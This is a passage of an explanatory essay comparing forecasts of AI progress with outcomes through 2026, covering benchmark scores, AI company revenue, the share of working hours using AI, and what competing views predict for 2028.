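Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters and attributes the errors partly to reading benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. A score that doubles from 2 to 4 percent gains only two points, but three more doublings take it to 32 percent. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

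One group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. That median was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. The respondents were also close on a software engineering test, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. So "almost everyone" is too strong, and the accuracy of forecasts depended a good deal on who made them.

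Forecasts of AI's economic effects had smaller errors than forecasts of what the models could do. FrontierMath scores reached about three times what Todd had expected, and the share of work tasks done with AI was about 1.4 times what most forecasters had expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now. Test scores and shares of work are not really comparable, but the pattern matches the GitHub records, where large gains in code led to small gains in releases.

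In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. He reviews it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, and add that he conceded in a podcast that his predictions about society were not even in the right direction. In November 2026 the commentator Hanania likewise wrote, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, that forecasts of rapid improvement in AI had come true but forecasts that it would transform the world so far had not.

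Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that the whole field overestimated how fast AI would take hold. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf ChatGPT*, a Czech report from August 2026, he had expected the world to change quickly after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He attributed the delay partly to the economy's enormous inertia, since people go on buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He also said that the technical parts for an AI equivalent of the iPhone already exist, but nobody has yet made the product. Parallel experiments by many developers could end the delay quite suddenly if the missing product is the main reason, but more apps won't help much if the main reason is inertia.

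### What revenue leaves out

The revenue forecast is the most impressive of those that came true early. Revenue also has an advantage over surveys, which may count people who tried AI only once. People who pay for AI every month are probably getting something from it.

But revenue can rise a long way without AI spreading to more people. A firm that buys a $20 monthly subscription for each of its 1,000 employees spends $20,000 a month. If it instead gives only its 50 programmers agents that cost $2,000 a month each, it spends $100,000, which is five times the revenue from a twentieth as many users. This probably describes part of the recent growth, because an agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question.

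Although revenue may overstate the use of AI where a few customers use it heavily, it may understate use where AI is cheap. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a firm that does the same work with AI as last year could spend 92 percent less on it. People's use of free chatbots, or of open-weight models on their own computers, adds little or nothing to AI companies' revenue.

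The usual figures also convert a recent month or so into a yearly rate, so $100 billion "by July" means the companies were earning at that pace, not that they had earned that much. Even a full year at that pace would be less than half a percent of American output in 2020. This revenue is also spending on an input. Firms buy AI before they know whether it will pay off, and early spending includes many experiments that they will abandon. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, which would disappoint investors but would be weak evidence of whether hospitals or builders were using AI well.

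### What each side should expect by 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, because they think human choices could lead to very different futures. In their guide, they did predict that the world in 2027 would look much as it did in 2025. Their thesis also implies little change by the end of 2028, at least in how most people work.

A difference is easiest to see in the share of American working hours in which people use AI. That share rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2028, it will be about 10 percent if it keeps adding the same number of points each year, or about 13 percent if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Either result would fit the normal-technology view. Todd forecast 12 percent by 2027 and thinks that may still happen, but if Todd's figure and the survey measure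 the same thing, the share would not reach 12 percent until the second half of 2028, even at the faster rate.

Those who expect agents to adapt to existing jobs should predict use well above both trends. To reach 20 percent of hours by the end of 2028, use would have to grow by about 60 percent a year, nearly twice the recent rate. They should also expect this growth outside technology companies. OpenAI's legal staff already rely heavily on its agent Codex, while legal workers at its business customers hardly use it. If the software is the main obstacle, most of that gap should close within two years of better agents.

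Narayanan and Kapoor bet that demand for software engineers will hold up and that gains in releases will keep lagging far behind gains in code. The opposite view implies that releases will start to catch up as agents take on review and testing, and that more of the new apps will find users. Employment is a less useful test because cheaper software could create more work for engineers under either view.

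Alexander's prediction is harder to check by 2028, because his range of two to ten years from 2025 runs from 2027 to 2035. The absence of a self-improvement loop in 2028 would rule out only the early part of that range. The pace of research inside the AI companies should give an earlier sign, if they let outsiders measure it. Baily and colleagues expect a noteworthy gain in productivity but say that its size and timing could vary widely, so an ordinary year for productivity in 2028 would not contradict their forecast.

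All of these comparisons are harder to make because AI companies are withholding their strongest models. If they still are in 2028, slow spread would be weaker evidence against the people who expected fast spread, because they assumed that firms could use those models.
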